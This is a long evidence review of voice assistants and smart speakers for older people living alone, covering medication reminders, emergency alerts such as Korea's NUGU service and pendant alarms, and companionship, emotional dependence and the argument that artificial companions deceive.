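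A person's response when a voice assistant asks about their medicine doesn't reliably show whether they took it. Someone who doesn't answer may have taken the tablet and gone out, and someone who says "yes" may be wrong. The researchers think that asking could make double doses less likely, which is plausible, but they did not count double doses.

Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues reviewed the 844 exchanges and found that 324 (38 percent) had broken down in some way. In 220 of these, people expected the device to use information from an earlier conversation. One man asked whether he had taken his heart pill that day, and the device said it was not sure and told him to try again. The device asked about pills every day but could not look up the answers. People turned to organisers, calendars and notes on the fridge, or asked someone else in the house, which a person living alone cannot do.

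An LLM-based assistant with a memory could answer the man's question, but only from what he had told it. If he had said "yes" that morning just to stop the reminder, the assistant might tell him in the evening that he had taken his pill, even if he hadn't.

Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents*, look back on this work and on a wider set of home studies with 26 pairs. They had first treated frequent use as a sign of success, but then saw that some people used the device a lot because they had to repeat failed requests. Carers did much of the setup, including most of the reminders and calendar entries, and tended to take over instead of continuing to teach the commands. These studies therefore show what a device and a carer can do together, but provide much less evidence about someone with the same memory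 problems and no carer at home.

*Feasibility of a Co-Designed Personalized Cognitive Reablement Program* (Yiannis, Macpherson and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised pilot trial in Australia. Fifteen people with early dementia or mild cognitive impairment received an Alexa display that prompted them towards their own goals, such as attending a weekly activity or taking daily medicines. Another 15 received their usual care and weekly information by email. Every participant had to have a carer who was in close contact at least half the time.

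After 12 weeks, nine of the 15 people with the display had met or exceeded their goals, according to them and their carers. The control group set no goals, so some of this success may come from choosing goals with a psychologist. The trial's 70 percent "adherence" rate refers to answering the device at least once a week about each goal, not to taking medicines.

The largest trial to measure medicine-taking by counting pills tested a tablet computer app, not a voice assistant. In *Effects of the Digital App “Support, Monitoring and Reminder Technology for Mild Dementia”*, Ghani, Thant and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,078 people with mild cognitive impairment in Spain and Sweden to standard care with or without the app, which reminded them about medicines and appointments. About a fifth lived alone, though all had an involved carer. Nurses counted the pills for each person's two most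 frequently taken medicines, and people were considered adherent if they had taken 80 to 110 percent of the prescribed amount of both.

After 18 months, an estimated 47 percent of the app group and 39 percent of the control group passed the pill count. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from 2 percentage points in favour of the control group to 20 in favour of the app group, so the app may have helped a good deal or not at all. At 12 months, the control group was slightly ahead. About 40 percent of participants dropped out, and the 18-month comparison is based on only 296 people. Pill counts also don't measure timing, so someone who took every tablet six hours late would pass.

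A spoken reminder might work better than an app on a tablet left in a drawer, but none of these studies can show whether it does. That would require a randomised trial of spoken reminders that measures medicine-taking by pill count or electronic bottle cap.

### Do reminders weaken memory?

Some older people worry that relying on reminders will weaken their memory. Wolfe (2025), in *Caregiving Artificial Intelligence Chatbot for Older Adults and Their Preferences, Well-Being*, reports interviews with 28 Americans aged 65 to 84, eight of whom lived alone. Each also tried Alexa with a researcher's help. Appointment reminders were the most popular feature. Of the 28 participants, 25 wanted them, and 21 wanted daily medication reminders. Yet several feared that depending on technology would lead to mental decline. Gwen, who had a reminder on her phone to take her vitamins, compared memory to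 a muscle and said that "if you don't use what you have, you lose it".

Wolfe sorts people into three groups by their attitude to technology. Adapters were keen to use it, resisters avoided it, and a group in between was wary of it. The participants had volunteered for a university research pool and travelled to the interview, so resisters were probably less common among them than among older people generally.

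Gwen argues that a reminder removes an occasion for practising memory, and that memory declines without practice. The first claim is clearly true of remembering her vitamins. The second could mean that she will lose the habit of taking them unprompted, or that her memory in general will get worse, and these need different evidence.

Psychologists call it cognitive offloading when people use something outside the head to reduce mental work. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (2021), Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff had people copy patterns on a screen. Those who could easily look back at the original relied on their memory less and copied better, but remembered the patterns less well in a surprise test. In another experiment, people who had to offload as much as possible but knew a test was coming avoided almost all of this loss. The experiments show that people may not learn what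 they offload, but not that offloading harms the ability to learn.

The main reply to the worry about relying on reminders is that offloading frees attention for other things. Storm and Stone's *Saving-Enhanced Memory* (2015) found that people remembered a second list of words better if they had been able to save the first list to a computer. The benefit disappeared when they could not count on the computer to save it. If the same holds for reminders, a speaker that sometimes fails may free very little attention, because its owner still has to remember to take the pill.

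Studies of people with memory problems give some support to this reply. In *SmartPrompt Reminder Application Improves Everyday Task Completion and Reduces Inefficient Behaviors* (Hackett, Lehman and colleagues, 2020), ten people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia did everyday tasks in a laboratory. They completed more of the tasks and spent less effort on checking when they had a phone reminder. *Metamemory*, a review, describes a four-week trial by Scullin and colleagues in which 52 people with mild cognitive impairment used a reminder or voice recorder app, and their prospective memory improved. But these people had the aid available, so the results are weak evidence of how they would have managed once it was gone.

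The best longer-term evidence is the trial by Ghani and colleagues. After 18 months, the app group scored 0.17 points higher than the control group on a 30-point test of mental function (confidence interval from 0.27 lower to 0.61 higher). This is mildly reassuring, since a large general decline would probably have shown up. However, the app also included memory games, which could have offset any harm, and half of its users opened it no more than 125 times in the first year, or about once every three days. The test is also too broad to detect whether people became better or worse at remembering their medication.

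In the Australian voice assistant trial, people with the display used more memory strategies than the control group after 12 weeks, but rated their memory ability no differently. Using the device's reminders may itself have counted as a strategy. Neither trial tested Gwen's worry, which would have meant taking the reminders away afterwards to see whether people had become worse at remembering unaided.

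So far, there is little evidence that older people should avoid reminders for fear of damaging their memory. Losing a habit is a more realistic concern, and in the laboratory medication task older people missed doses when the computer failed to prompt them. Someone who keeps a pill organiser beside the kettle still has a cue if the speaker fails.

### Prompting and nagging

A reminder supports a person's own plan when she has chosen its purpose and timing, and when her response affects what happens next. It becomes nagging when it keeps repeating after she has done the task or decided against it, or when she cannot do it just then. In the design sessions run by Mathur, Dhodapkar and colleagues, one participant hoped the assistant would be respectful and "not nosey like my alarm I keep snoozing". Another wanted to be able to tell it when to remind them again.

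Frequent prompts can also put people off. The pair with five medication times a day found the questions tiresome and left the study. Some people also found the praise excessive. Each "yes" originally set off eight seconds of cheering and clapping, which the researchers cut to two seconds of cheering. Yet people also said they wanted persistence, and one woman felt "less pressure to remember my routine" because the device would ask. People may welcome a daily question about a heart tablet but not one about drinking water.

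An and colleagues found in their review that older people generally want full control over such systems. Zubatiy and colleagues are now trying an LLM-based assistant, also called Robin, with people living independently in assisted living apartments. Twice a day, at times they choose, it gives them reminders and tells them the weather and the day's activities. The study has no results yet.

A person living alone may still need help to set up reminders, and the helper can easily end up deciding what they are and when they play. A daughter who enters the times in an app may choose eight o'clock because it seems reasonable to her, even though her mother gets up at ten. It would be better for the mother to choose the times, within any limits her doctor or pharmacist sets, and for the daughter to enter them. They also need to agree who will update the reminders when a prescription changes, because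 the speaker will otherwise keep announcing a tablet that the doctor has stopped.

Older adults should be able to silence a reminder without anyone's permission. But postponing today's reminder and deleting it for good should require clearly different commands, since one woman cancelled her recurring alarm by mistake. If an irritated reply can delete a reminder permanently, a person living alone may not notice for weeks that it has stopped.

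## Emergency calls and alerts

A woman who misses a reminder can often still take her tablet when she next looks at the organiser. If she is lying on the bathroom floor with a broken hip, nobody will come to help unless they find out.

In an emergency, an older person living alone can call out to a smart speaker, a sensor can raise an alarm, or a service can detect that the person has not moved or responded. Care programmes often combine these methods, but each requires something different of someone who has fallen, is confused or cannot speak clearly.

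### What each kind of alarm requires

To get help through a NUGU speaker, a person has to say "SOS" or "Aria, save me", according to Asia Economy. The person must be conscious, remember the phrase, and say it clearly and loudly enough for the microphone. This can work well for someone who has fallen but is thinking clearly. Asia Economy's *"Save Me" AI Speaker Saves Life of an 80-Year-Old Living Alone* reported that a man in Yangju fell in his bathroom early one morning and couldn't move or make a phone call, but the speaker picked up his shout. But a confused person may call for her late husband instead of saying the phrase, and a stroke can slur the speech of someone who remembers it.

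After an alert, staff have to reach the person who needs help. SK Telecom's *AI-Powered Safety Nets* (2024) describes a control centre that calls back three times. Someone on the floor may not be able to reach the phone, so it helps if staff can also talk to them through the speaker, as they could in the rural Korean programme. People, like voice assistants, can misjudge unclear speech. Lim's *An Elderly Stroke Patient Asked for Help* reports that the family of a man in his 80s alleged that emergency staff took his calls for a prank and left him unattended for nearly seven hours.

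A sensor can raise an alarm without any speech. The newest equipment in Korea's national emergency service for older people living alone includes a wearable fall detector, according to *2026년 독거노인 장애인 응급안전안심서비스 사업안내* (2026), Gyeongnam Province's guide to running the service. When the device detects a fall, it calls 119 through a gateway, a box in the home that connects the sensors to the service. The wearer has 15 seconds to cancel. The device only helps if she is wearing it and it detects the fall, which may be harder if she slides slowly off a chair. A confused person might also press cancel.

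The same wearable works differently if it measures a heart rate of 40 beats a minute or lower. The gateway asks whether she needs help and tells her to press the call button if she does, which she can't do if she has passed out.

The third method, detecting that a person has not moved or responded, requires no action from that person but is slow. The Korean service lists a home as inactive when its sensors detect no movement for an hour, and each local government decides how long staff wait before checking, up to six hours. Staff make these checks at least twice a day on weekdays. On weekends and holidays, a central team checks once a day, and only on people selected by local staff, who can select at most a fifth of users. A door sensor helps staff tell whether someone has gone out.

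Most of the older gateways also have a radar sensor that detects breathing and heartbeat, so that a person napping counts as active. A person lying unconscious within the sensor's five-metre range would presumably count as active too.

### False alarms and reliance on silence

Compliance means acting on an alert, as when a daughter gets a fall alert on her phone and drives to her mother's home. Reliance on silence means assuming that all is well because no alert has sounded, as when she goes to bed without calling her mother.

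False alarms mainly erode compliance, the tendency to act on an alert, because people remember them when the next alert sounds. A daughter who has driven over for four false alarms may finish her dinner before leaving for the fifth alert. Her mother may get used to pressing cancel as soon as the system speaks, and do so on the day she has really fallen. But false alarms are not a good reason to distrust the system when it is silent, since a sensor that goes off at the slightest bump may miss very few falls.

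Missed events should make people less likely to treat the lack of an alert as a sign of safety, but only if they find out about them. If a mother living alone falls, lies there for ten minutes, gets up and tells nobody, her daughter's phone shows nothing unusual. The mother may not know that the sensor missed the fall either, if she blacked out or assumed that it had been reported. If she lived with her husband, he would have seen the fall and noticed that no alarm sounded.

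Real emergencies are also too rare to show people how reliable a sensor is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman has a serious fall every two years, and that her sensor misses one in five of these falls and gives a false alarm every week. Over ten years, she will have on average one missed fall and about 520 false alarms. She will probably conclude that the sensor is too sensitive, although missing a serious fall is more dangerous.

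Designers can usually reduce either missed emergencies or false alarms by accepting more of the other. A speaker that treats anything resembling "help me" as an emergency will miss fewer cries but raise more false alarms. This is often a good trade for someone living alone, provided that trained staff check each call before sending an ambulance, because a missed cry can leave the person on the floor all night, while a false alarm can be resolved in a two-minute conversation.

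### 328 calls for help

SK Telecom (2020) reported that users of its NUGU care service called for help 328 times between May 2019 and April 2020. Staff confirmed 23 of these calls (7 percent) as emergencies, such as chest pain, breathing difficulty or injury, and the callers received immediate medical help. The service had about 3,200 users by the end of the period, all older people living alone.

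The company did not publish a breakdown of the other 305 calls. Some probably came from misrecognised speech or from people trying out the phrase. Others may have come from people who were in pain but felt better after talking to someone, or who needed help getting up but not an ambulance. Even if all 305 were false alarms, that would be only about one for every ten users over the year, which seems acceptable given the 23 rescues.

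The 7 percent is the share of calls that turned out to be emergencies. Judging how well the service protects people would require the share of emergencies that led to a call, but nobody counted the emergencies. If one user in 50 had a fall that year and could not get up, there would have been 64 such falls, nearly three times the number of rescues for all causes. SK Telecom's figures do not show whether people who did not get through to the service phoned a relative, got up on their own or died.

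The table takes its totals for July 2020 from Asia Economy's *Meeting AI Care 'Aria' Doubles Activity Range of Elderly Living Alone*, for 2021 from Koo's *"Aria, Save Me" SKT AI Care Saves 100 Seniors*, and for 2023 from Asia Economy's *"Save Aria" SKT Surpasses 500 Emergency Care Rescue Cases*. The periods overlap, and later totals cover more users and more years.

| Period | Calls for help | Rescues | Rescues as a share of calls |
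|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 to April 2020 | 328 | 23 | 7% |
| Total by end of July 2020 | 519 | 33 | 6% |
| April 2019 to May 2021 | 1,978 | 100 | 5% |
| April 2019 to early May 2023 | about 6,000 | over 500 | about 8% |

Subtracting the 2021 totals from the 2023 totals gives about 4,000 calls and 400 rescues, a rescue rate of 10 percent. The rise in the rate could mean that users were sicker, that fewer calls were accidental, or that the company counted rescues more generously.

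In 2024 SK Telecom said it had saved the lives of over 1,000 older people, but it didn't give the total number of calls. The figure probably counts rescues rather than deaths prevented. According to Koo, only 5 percent of the first 100 rescues were for immediately life-threatening conditions such as a heart attack. Another 81 percent were for other illnesses, 11 percent were for falls and similar accidents, and 3 percent were visits to people with depression. Some of these people would have survived without the speaker, but the help could still be important. One later caller, an 83-year-old woman in Changwon, had fractured a vertebra and needed surgery.

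By 2023, 74 percent of calls came between evening and early morning, when relatives are asleep and welfare offices are closed. The security firm that covers nights for NUGU can take these calls, but an ordinary speaker that can only call a relative's mobile phone is much less useful at night if the relative silences the phone at bedtime.

### Six months in Pyeongchang

The rural Korean programme combined calling for help by voice with checks on people who did not respond. *Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community* (2025) describes 100 people in Pyeongchang County who used it for six months. Their average age was 76, 84 were women, and about two-thirds lived alone. The speaker checked in on them, and a "help me" command connected them to a control centre at any hour. Each person also received five automated telephone calls about their health. Staff from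 the county's public health centre installed the speakers and Wi-Fi and taught people to use them.

The programme's main aim was to reduce the burden on family carers, but it did not clearly do so. Carers' average burden score fell from 17.1 to 16.2 on a scale from 0 to 88 (95% confidence interval for the change: −2.17 to 0.24). Carers did feel less strongly that the older person expected them to be the only source of support (p = 0.003), but this was one of 22 questions, and the result narrowly misses the usual stricter threshold for testing that many.

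The older people's own scores improved more:

| Measure | Scale | Before | After | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (lower is better) | 0–27 | 5.68 | 4.02 | −1.66 | <0.001 |
| Anxiety (lower is better) | 0–21 | 2.97 | 2.18 | −0.79 | 0.008 |
| Quality of life (higher is better) | 0–57 | 27.3 | 28.8 | +1.53 | 0.048 |

A second, more general measure of quality of life hardly changed. The average change in anxiety is printed as −0.79, which falls outside its confidence interval of −1.37 to −0.81, so at least one of these numbers must be a misprint.

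The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the programme caused these improvements. Home visits from health staff, the time of year or being in a study could have contributed. One of the researchers worked for SK Telecom, which made the speaker and the calling system.

People used the speaker on a median of 184 of 214 days and answered nearly all the automated calls. Responses were missed only in the fifth-month round, where five were recorded as failed connections, three as failures to verify the speaker's identity and one as a refusal to talk. None was a medical emergency. A service that sends someone out after every missed response will make many unnecessary trips, which is one argument for phoning the person first.

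The speaker activated the "help me" command three times in six months, each time by misinterpreting something else. The system recorded no real emergencies. This is not very surprising, since 100 users would have produced about one rescue every 17 months at the rate of NUGU's first year. But 40 of the participants had fallen in the year before the study, and the researchers do not report how many fell during it, so some may have fallen without calling for help. The pilot shows that people will keep such a system at home for months, but it does not show whether the system works in an emergency.

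The study also left out many of the people who would find a speaker hardest to use. Of 556 people who met the basic criteria, the researchers excluded 128 for hearing impairment and 59 for cognitive impairment. Another 250 declined to take part.

### When the speaker misrecognises the words

Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, measured how much harder speech recognition becomes when the speaker has dementia. Two versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, transcribed recordings of 83 older Americans reading Alexa commands aloud over a video call. Thirty of the speakers had no cognitive impairment, 28 had mild impairment and 25 had dementia.

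The researchers compared the results by word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the person said. It averaged about 0.12 for people without impairment, 0.14 for people with mild impairment and 0.32 for people with dementia. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant.

At a word error rate of 0.32, the software would make about two errors in a six-word command such as "Alexa, turn off the bedroom light", compared with fewer than one at 0.12. The consequences depend on which words are wrong. Missing "the" does no harm, but mistaking "off" for "on" reverses the command. A call for help as short as "Aria, save me" has few words that the software can miss without losing the meaning.

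People with dementia spoke more quietly and slowly, and their voices varied more in loudness from one vibration to the next. Quiet speech and this variation in loudness were both associated with more transcription errors, which is worrying because someone who is hurt and frightened may speak the same way. The larger version of Whisper narrowed the gap, so newer models may do even better.

The figures do not apply directly to emergencies. Participants read prepared sentences into a microphone, whereas someone who has fallen has to decide what to say and may be in a different room from the device. Cohn and colleagues also excluded four people with severe impairment, and two with dementia who had so much trouble saying the wake word that the device recorded very few of their commands. For people like these, a button would be safer than a spoken phrase. However, a care service can program its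 software to listen for a few emergency phrases, which is easier than transcribing everything.

### Pendant alarms that nobody pressed

Pendant alarms, which let people call for help by pressing a button worn around the neck, long predate smart speakers. In *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, Fleming and Brayne (2008) followed 110 people over 90, mostly in Cambridge, England, for a year. Some lived at home, some in sheltered housing (flats with a warden on call) and some in care homes. The study recorded 143 falls in which the person was alone and could not get up without help.

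A pendant alarm or call bell was available in 141 of these falls, but people did not use it in 113 (80 percent). They hardly ever used it in care homes and hospitals, where staff were close by. In ordinary homes and sheltered housing, which are more relevant to people living alone, they did not use it in 51 of 75 falls (68 percent).

Thirty-eight of the 141 falls left the person on the floor for more than an hour, and in 37 of those cases nobody had used the alarm. When people did use one, help nearly always came within the hour, so the difficulty was getting people to use them.

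Some people were not wearing their alarm pendants. One person had put theirs on the bedside table before undressing, then fell, could not reach it and lay on the floor all night. A smart speaker in the bedroom might well have helped. It would also suit someone who keeps her pendant on the back of a chair because she does not think she needs it yet.

Others were wearing the alarm but decided not to press it. One woman held back "for fear of being taken into hospital", and another person wanted to get up without help. People would still have these reasons with a speaker. Under the Korean guide, staff should discourage 119 calls when there is no real emergency. This is understandable, but it could make such people even more hesitant. It would be better to tell them that they can call just because they can't get up, and that a call does not have to end in hospital.

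Confusion was another obstacle. People with severe cognitive impairment had about eight times the odds of lying on the floor for more than an hour, although the confidence interval was very wide (2.1 to 31). One confused woman wrongly believed she had set off her alarm. She could make the same mistake with a smart speaker unless it answered her and kept talking until someone came.

The participants were older and frailer than most smart speaker owners, and the study is now 18 years old. It still gives a reason to doubt that people who have an emergency function at home will use it. SK Telecom's figures include only people who called, so they cannot show whether the same problem occurs with speakers.

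### Power cuts, outages and withdrawn services

One of the Cambridge participants pressed his pendant after a fall, but it did not work because there had been a power cut the day before. A smart speaker may also fail to reconnect without help once the power is back.

Users can cause the same failure by unplugging the gateway. The Korean guide tells them not to and adds that the gateway uses only about 500 won of electricity a month, well under a dollar, presumably because some people unplug it to save money.

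A speaker can also fail when everything in the home is working. On October 20, 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud computing service disrupted Alexa for hours. Speakers did not respond, and some owners reported that their morning alarms had not sounded. Someone who fell that morning could not have known Alexa was down unless she had already tried to use it.

Companies can end a service permanently. Amazon launched Alexa Together in 2021 as a paid subscription that connected older people to a staffed emergency line and sent alerts to their relatives. It closed the service in June 2024. Customers who had given up a pendant for it had to find a replacement, and anyone who overlooked the notice could have gone on believing they still had an emergency line. Public programmes carry a similar risk. SK Telecom initially paid for the speakers, content and internet connections in its own programme, and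 Cho reported in *Calling 119 after shouting 'Save Aria'... AI Care Saves 23 Elderly People* that relying on one company would make it hard to extend the service across the country.

A service can rely less on silence as a sign that someone is safe by having each device send a regular signal and checking when one is missing. SK Telecom flags speakers that have been unused or switched off for a long time. From 2026, the Korean national service also requires local centres to list each month the homes with no power, data or detected activity for five days or more. These lists help find broken equipment, but five days is far too long to leave someone who has fallen and can't get up.

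### Choosing a fallback

An emergency fallback has to work when the speaker fails, so the two should share as few causes of failure as possible. Suppose a speaker and a pendant each have a 5 percent chance of being out of order when a woman needs help. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that both are out of order is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or one in 400. Now suppose that power cuts that disable both devices account for 2 of each device's 5 percentage points. The chance that both are out of order rises to about 2.1 percent, or one in 48, so the second device protects her much less than she thinks.

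A second smart speaker in the bedroom makes it more likely that a microphone will pick up the user's voice, but it is a poor fallback because it depends on the same electricity, router, company and spoken phrase as the first. A mobile phone is a better fallback, but the user has to keep it charged and within reach, even in the bathroom.

The table shows how some common arrangements cope with different problems.

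| Arrangement | Power cut | Home internet down | She cannot speak clearly | She is unconscious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smart speaker | Fails | Fails | May fail | Fails |
| Mobile phone in her pocket | Works while charged, if the network is up | Works | May fail | Usually fails |
| Pendant alarm with a base unit | Depends on the base unit's battery | Depends on how it connects | Works | Fails |
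| Fall detector linked to a gateway | Depends on the gateway's battery | Depends on how it connects | Works | Works if it detects the fall |
| Neighbour who expects a call each morning | Works | Works if she calls by mobile or knocks | Works | Works, but perhaps not until morning |

No single arrangement brings help quickly in every situation. For someone who can afford both, a speaker and a fall detector with its own mobile connection cover most situations, and a neighbour covers nights when she is not wearing the detector and cannot call. The neighbour needs a key and a clear agreement about what to do if the expected call does not come, such as "ring twice, then come round" rather than "keep an eye on me".

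Asia Economy's *Sancheong-gun, AI Integrated Care Project Draws Attention* reports that an older person living alone in Sancheong County, who felt dizzy and partly paralysed early in the morning, phoned their child and shouted to the smart speaker at the same time. Doing both is sensible when possible, because the person doesn't have to wait for one call to fail before trying the other.

She should also test each arrangement, because emergencies are too rare to reveal a fault in time. Once a month, after warning the service, she could call for help from the bathroom floor or wherever she is most likely to fall, with the door closed and the television on. If nobody answers, she can find out why.

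## Companionship and emotional dependence

Emergencies are rare, but a person who lives alone may spend every evening in silence. A voice assistant can relieve that silence in several ways, with different risks.

A voice assistant can provide company just by being a voice in the room, as when it says good morning or plays the radio and the home feels less empty. Some people also enjoy talking to it, such as by asking for a joke or help with a crossword, and would be just as happy with another assistant or a talkative neighbour. Attachment is a bond with one particular assistant, so a replacement would not feel the same. People who are emotionally dependent need the assistant in order to manage their feelings, and they become distressed when it is unavailable or struggle to limit their use.

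A woman who thanks her speaker every night may be doing none of these things. If it breaks and she misses only the radio, she was not attached to it.

A man who is sad for a few days after his smart speaker breaks, and rings his brother, was attached to it but may not have been emotionally dependent on it. If he still cannot calm down or sleep without it weeks later, he probably was dependent.

A preference for the voice assistant over visitors is harder to judge, because it also depends on who the visitors are. It is sensible if a woman's only visitor is a nephew who keeps asking about her will. There is more reason to worry if she turns away people whose company she used to enjoy, or if she wants to see them but cannot stop talking to the assistant.

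### Five residents in supported housing

Astell and Clayton followed five residents of a British supported housing scheme, aged 87 to 95, who each had a Google Home speaker for eight weeks. All were widowed and lived alone in their own rooms or flats, with shared meals and staff on site from nine to six. A technology company installed the speakers, showed the residents how to use them and left instructions.

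At the start, Jack, aged 92, said he was lonely all the time. His wife had recently died, and he found it hardest after the evening meal, when everyone went back to their rooms. Angela and Jean, both 87, were sometimes lonely, while Susan and Peter rarely or never were. The names are pseudonyms.

Astell and Clayton attribute the speaker's benefits to presence, the sense of having company, and agency, having some control over being alone. Jean said the speaker made her feel "there is a presence in the room which is rather nice". A phone call requires someone else to answer, but residents could hear a voice from the speaker whenever they chose. This could matter a great deal to people who spend much of their time waiting for their families to ring.

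Much of what the residents described was simply having a voice in the room. Jack woke to the speaker's alarm, listened to the news, asked it for help with his crossword and played classical music until bedtime. Angela said it "filled the gap between television programs". Astell and Clayton compare this to chatting with a companion during the advertisements, but Angela had told them she used it only for music. A radio could have provided that, although a voice-controlled speaker is easier for someone who has trouble getting up.

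Some residents seemed attached to the speaker. Jack said that being without it would be "like losing somebody in my flat", and Peter, who was not lonely, said it was becoming a friend. All five residents wanted to keep it, and Angela bought one of her own.

The evidence that the speakers reduced loneliness is weak. The house manager chose the five residents, the study had no comparison group, and Astell and Clayton report no loneliness scores taken after the eight weeks. They write that all three lonely residents felt less lonely, but Angela's quoted remarks are about what such devices could do for isolated people, and Jean said she always felt lonely because it was part of her personality. In Tang and colleagues' study of people in ordinary homes, 12 of 13 reported no change in how socially connected they felt.

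### Interviews with Korean doll and robot owners

Some owners of Korean companion robots describe much stronger feelings. Geo News' *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026), an AFP report, describes Bang Chun-ja, a 78-year-old woman who lives alone with a Hyodol doll and says she prefers it to people. "When I'm with Hyodol, I never get hurt," she said. She had become severely depressed after back surgery and has limited contact with her daughter.

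The Korea Herald interviewed four robot owners, who described their robots as human or as family. Kim Choong-ki, a man in his 60s, said he felt "so empty" when his Hyodol was away for a month being repaired, and just waited for it to come back. Jin Deok-soon received hers for a three-month trial and could not bear to return it. Yoon Jae-duk said that his conversations at senior centres rarely last long, so he wants to hurry home to talk to his robot, Dasom.

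Kim and Jin were clearly attached. Kim may also have been emotionally dependent, but waiting unhappily for a month is not enough to show it. An interview cannot show whether Yoon is leaving good company for a robot or had found the company poor before he had one.

These accounts also cannot show how common such attachment is. Hyodol's maker says about 14,500 of the dolls are in use, but reporters met only a handful of owners, and people who soon stopped using the doll are unlikely to be interviewed.

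Hyodol's makers also encourage attachment in ways that makers of ordinary speakers do not. Kim Ji-hee, who runs the company, told AFP that she designed the doll to show its users unconditional love and to seem dependent on them, because many older Koreans feel empty once their families no longer need them. The doll asks its owner to pat its head or share a snack. When the owner comes home, it says, "Grandma, where have you been? I waited for you all day."

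### The Guangzhou survey

*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) reports a survey of people aged 60 and over in Guangzhou, in southern China, between March and May 2026. The researchers recruited participants through six community health centres and the surrounding neighbourhoods. Of the 500 questionnaires, 38 were not returned, 23 lacked important answers and 12 contained contradictions, which left 427.

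In the previous three months, 168 of the 427 participants (39 percent) had used AI for company, to share everyday experiences, to express emotions or to seek reassurance. The other 259 had not used AI or had used it only for practical tasks. Of the 168 users, 84 percent talked to Doubao, a Chinese chatbot app, and some used DeepSeek or Kimi. About a quarter of the 168 used AI in these ways at least five days a week, and over a third did so less than once a week.

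Chen and colleagues measured loneliness with three questions, scored from 3 to 9 in total, where higher means lonelier. They measured connectedness on a scale from 0 to 30, using six questions about how many relatives and friends people were in touch with, could confide in and could ask for help.

The users had fewer human ties than the non-users, with an average connectedness score of 14.4 against 16.6, but they were less lonely (5.01 against 5.87). Chen and colleagues then adjusted for differences in age, education, income, health, living alone, recent bereavement and other circumstances. At the average connectedness score of 15.7, users were 1.175 points less lonely than comparable non-users (95 percent confidence interval 0.891 to 1.459). This gap shrank by 0.587 points for every five extra points of connectedness:

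gap = 1.175 − 0.587 × (connectedness − 15.7) / 5

| Connectedness score | Loneliness of non-users | Loneliness of users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (a quarter of people score this or lower) | 6.67 | 5.06 | 1.61 |
| 16 (the middle score) | 6.01 | 4.87 | 1.14 |
| 20 (a quarter score this or higher) | 5.35 | 4.68 | 0.67 |

The gap was largest among people with few human ties. AI conversation may help most when people have nobody else to talk to. But well-connected people also have less loneliness to reduce, which would narrow the gap for them anyway.

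The survey also measured emotional dependence by asking the 168 users to rate four statements from 1 to 5: that they relied on AI to calm themselves, felt unsettled when their usual app was unavailable, found it hard to stop or limit conversations, and found it hard to manage their emotions without those conversations. The average was 2.69. Among people who used AI about equally often and had similar human ties, each extra point of dependence was associated with 0.752 more points of loneliness (0.493 to 1.010). How often people used AI had no clear link with loneliness.

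These two results are compatible because the first compares users with non-users and the second compares users with one another. Together, they suggest that a user would need a dependence score of about 4.25, or about 1.56 points above the users' average (1.175 ÷ 0.752), to be as lonely as the average non-user. This is only an approximation because the two figures come from separate calculations.

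The survey cannot show whether talking to an AI made people less lonely or whether people who were already less lonely were more willing to try it, because respondents answered it only once. Some people may also have tried an app, found it no comfort and deleted it before the survey. They would count as non-users, which would make the remaining users look better off.

Loneliness and dependence may be linked because lonely people rely more on AI, or because relying on it reduces their contact with other people. Long-standing depression could also cause both, and the survey did not measure it. Surveying the same people over several years would help show which came first, and a randomised trial would give better evidence of cause.

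The sample was not random either. Chen and colleagues chose health centres that were willing to help, and the most isolated people may rarely visit one. The 39 percent figure is therefore not an estimate for older people in Guangzhou or elsewhere. The four dependence questions are new, and nobody has yet checked them against an established measure.

The survey covered AI apps in general and did not separate spoken conversations from typed ones. Only 67 of the 427 people lived alone, and 29 of those used AI for company. The survey gives stronger support for measuring companionship and dependence separately than for the claim that a smart speaker helps someone who lives alone.

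### The objection that artificial companions deceive

*In The Hands Of Machines* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) argues that it is wrong to give older people robots as companions. The argument is about robots, but it would apply equally to a voice assistant offered as a friend. It has five steps:

1. Robots cannot feel friendship, love or concern. At most they can imitate them.
2. A person who feels cared for by a robot therefore does so because she mistakenly believes, perhaps without realising it, that it cares about her.
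3. Most people want to be loved and to have friends, and do not merely want to believe that they are loved.
4. Happiness that depends on the mistake does not give her what she wants, so it does not make her better off and may harm her.
5. Intending to deceive someone is wrong even if it makes her happier, because it treats her as an object to be manipulated.

Sparrow and Sparrow support the first step by arguing that caring for someone includes responding as a fellow creature who can also suffer and die. They accept that there would be nothing wrong with robot friends that had real feelings, but think such robots are very unlikely. To support the third step, they use the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives people a convincing illusion of a better life. They say most people would not exchange their real lives for that illusion.

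The usual reply is that the second step is wrong, because many people know exactly what the device is and value it anyway. Peter, in the British housing scheme, called it "the next best thing" for someone without a companion in the room. If his pleasure does not depend on a false belief, the rest of the argument does not apply to him.

Sparrow and Sparrow anticipated this reply. They accept that people may enjoy a robot without being deceived, and compare this to enjoying an interesting view from the window, which is pleasant but a poor substitute for human contact. This is a prediction about how much good the robot will do and no longer a moral objection, since giving a housebound man a better view does not wrong him.

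Their stronger answer is that people can make the mistake unconsciously. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of 58 sources, note that people may respond to a chatbot as if it had a mind even when they know it is artificial. The disagreement is then about whether this automatic response counts as being deceived. It seems too strong to say it always does, since people cry at films without believing that anyone has died.

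The argument applies more strongly to some products than others. A speaker that plays the radio doesn't deceive anyone, but the Hyodol doll says it has waited all day, which is false. Kim Ji-hee wrote that line to feel like the warmest possible welcome. Many owners will take it as play, but a woman with dementia might worry about leaving the doll alone and stop going out.

False impressions can also cause practical harm. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) warn that a robot's appearance and behaviour can make it seem sentient, which encourages people to trust it with tasks it cannot do.

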